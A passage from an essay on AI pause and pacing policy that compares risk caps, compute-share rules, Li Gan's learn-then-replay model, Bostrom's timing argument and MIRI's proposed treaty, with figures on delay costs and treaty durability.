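The group would start with the simple pause and work towards the risk cap, with the second or third option in between. It considers the risk cap the best rule if governments can implement it well, because it slows companies only when slowing them reduces the danger. But the cap depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them to find the risk acceptable, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is less precise but harder to manipulate.

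These rules are domestic, so competition from China limits how long they can last. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. American regulators could therefore impose about a year of delay before China caught up, which is roughly what Amodei asked for in his September essay.

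### Learning first and catching up later

A government that adopted such rules would like to promise that the danger will stay below a certain level and that the delay will not let a rival get ahead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines when a government could keep both promises. He calls the first a risk ceiling and the second a development deadline.

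His model begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Under the deadline, no stage of development can arrive more than 12 months late, so the laboratory has at most 30 months.

At the productivity Gan assumes, a month of safety research at the usual level makes every later model 8.3% less dangerous. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory must halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the laboratory's computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and the laboratory could not keep both promises under any policy.

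Under Gan's solution, learn-then-replay, the laboratory does only safety research for up to a year. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, but later. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the laboratory has four times as much. It can then do the postponed research with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety or for customers.

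If safety research is as productive as assumed, this policy can keep both promises while customers lose as little as 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. That version starts with 7.5 months of safety work. A more cautious version starts with a full year of learning and then puts all spare computing power into safety. It keeps both promises even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, but customers lose 13% of the five-year value.

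The losses look much worse over a shorter period. In the first two years, customers lose about half the value under the cheapest policy and all of it under the cautious one. The five-year losses are small because most of the value comes after the policy has ended. A politician who faces an election within two years would care more about the two-year figures.

All these results rest on judgements. Gan takes the 18 months, the year of lead and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, and Gan's figure for it comes from the group's guess that good regulation could cut that 75% to 40%. Gan also cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%.

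A lower full-speed risk would not change what customers lose under the cautious policy, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the danger, but they would get less in return. If safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the cautious policy leaves a risk of 8%, compared with 75% in his full-speed benchmark. For the same loss, the policy would reduce risk by about 9 percentage points instead of 67 if the full-speed risk were 10%. If the final stage took 36 months at full speed, the cautious policy would reduce five-year value by 43% rather than 13%.

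### When customers would feel the loss

The next table compares three policies month by month by applying Gan's formula for the value of AI services to each policy's division of computing power. The second column is his version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, with about 67% of computing power for customers, 25% for safety and 8% for research.

| Month | Minimum shares | Cheapest learn-then-replay | Cautious learn-then-replay |
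|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 114% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 97% | 72% | 0% |
| 18 | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| 24 | 60% | 63% | 0% |
| After month 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Value of services to customers, as a share of their value at full speed*

Under minimum shares, customers would be better off for the first 11 months, because the laboratory would have to use more of its computing power to serve them. By month 18, they would get less than half of what full-speed development would have given them. The rule would probably be popular for most of its first year, which its supporters could easily mistake for lasting approval.

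Learn-then-replay has the opposite problem. It takes away a service that people already use, which they would resent much more than not getting a better one. A government could reduce this resentment by leaving some computing power for existing customers during the learning phase, but then learning would take longer.

The loss eventually disappears in all three columns, which makes pacing look very different from a lasting halt. This is partly because Gan's model stops at AI that surpasses the top experts, so full-speed development can't pull further ahead once it reaches that level. If AI kept improving after that, a year's delay would still cause a loss every year, as in the example of a freeze lifted after one year.

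The rules also differ in what happens if safety research is less productive than expected. Minimum shares fix the dates of development, so customers know roughly what they will lose, but the danger may stay high. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer running dangerous models. A rule that restricted research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points. A risk ceiling limits the danger but lets the delay grow. The ceiling that Gan simulates would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. The opportunity cost would then keep growing much as it would under a halt treaty.

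### Whether to pause early or late

A month of delay does most good at the beginning in Gan's baseline. Its value is

mA − w,

where A is the total danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of research at the usual level removes a fraction of 0.086, and the early model adds only 0.002. The month is therefore worth about 0.117. Later, less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. After month 15.9, another month of waiting adds more danger than it removes.

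In this baseline, a 12-month pause at the very start, with research computing power moved to safety work, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

A later pause can reduce risk more than one at the start if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models become out of date. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin the pause is then month 9.2, which reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Either change alone makes almost no difference.

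The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when smarter AI could help with safety research and going too fast is riskier. Gan takes most of his numbers from the group but reaches the opposite conclusion in his baseline, because he assumes that early lessons keep their full value. In its draft, MIRI rejects a late pause because it doubts that early human-level AI could solve the safety problem quickly or that people could trust the AI's work. It also expects the hardest problems to appear only when mistakes can no longer be corrected.

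The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a late pause, but he measures the harm of delay in lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

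When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than roughly 2.5% of its current value. If the risk falls from 50% to 45%, the chance of survival rises by a tenth, so waiting is clearly better. If it falls from 5% to 4.5%, the chance of survival rises by only about 0.5%, so launching is better. For most of the values Bostrom considers, the best delay is at most a few years. He often recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

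About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about the same number of preventable deaths, so the annual toll would be enormous but wouldn't rise. That toll would begin only when superintelligence could otherwise have arrived, and people might then suddenly find the limit intolerable.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. The forum version warns that a complete judgement would have to include other factors. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer to reduce the risk of extinction. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

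### Features meant to slow fatigue

People may accept a limit more willingly if they know when it expires, and governments that want to extend it must make the case for it again. Under Plan A, an earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

A known end date also gives each side a reason to prepare for it, and perhaps to defect just before it, as in the repeated game. If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress when the agreement ends, so Plan A includes a way for each country to destroy the other's chips.

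The pause might not even last until its expiry date. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper, estimates how long two rivals would find a pause worthwhile. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can pull ahead sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Once the response time falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last 31.8 months, still far short of five years. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting.

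MIRI's treaty has no expiry date, and a country that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. The other members may still act against it if it then races to build superintelligence. Governments might hesitate to join an agreement that they could leave only by giving up their computing power.

**Continued use of existing models.** Both kinds of proposal let customers keep using most of the AI they already have, at least outside the learning phase of Gan's policy. This keeps the opportunity cost low in the first year and gives companies revenue while they wait.

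Letting countries keep their chips makes the treaty cheaper to obey, but the chips that run existing models can also train new ones. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a country with many chips could break the treaty and reach superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild.

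Customers could also help a company prepare for the end of a pause. Their conversations are useful training data, and an outside firm could use the company's models to produce more. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data.

**Shared benefits.** Under MIRI's proposed treaty, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful projects, and poorer countries would get help paying for monitoring. Non-members could not buy advanced chips or sell AI services to members. Joining could be a good deal for countries with no hope of building frontier models, which also have the most to gain from cheap access to today's AI.

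The offer is less attractive to a country that could build the forbidden models itself. The coalition can share only what it allows its members to have, so as the technology advances, the value of defecting grows faster than the value of membership. The United States would also be sharing an advantage it now has largely to itself.

Sharing safety research looks more promising, because its value grows with the danger. In Gan's example, a pause in which both countries do the same amount of verified safety research stays worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9. But inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and publishing the results could help countries outside the agreement.

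**Exit conditions tied to safety evidence.** The draft treaty suggests lifting the halt when researchers have been solving safety problems for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a single project under worldwide supervision is ready to continue. Such conditions remind people why they are forgoing the benefits of more advanced AI and give laboratories a reason to invest in safety. They also avoid lifting a limit on a fixed date, when the danger may be no smaller.

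It is hard to say what evidence would satisfy the experts. During a halt, researchers can test their methods only on the permitted models, and the authors expect the hardest problems to appear in more capable ones. A cautious expert could therefore always ask for more evidence. The companies would have billions of dollars at stake in the experts accepting the evidence, and more each year, so the pressure on the experts would grow even if the evidence did not.

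A government could combine an expiry date with a safety test, but it would have to decide what happens if the experts disagree. If the limit ends unless the experts vote to renew it, the companies can end it just by preventing agreement. If it continues until the experts vote to lift it, a few doubters can keep it in place for years, as local vetoes kept Japan's reactors shut. The second rule would be more likely to survive people growing tired of the limit, but it could also preserve an expensive limit long after most experts thought the danger had passed.
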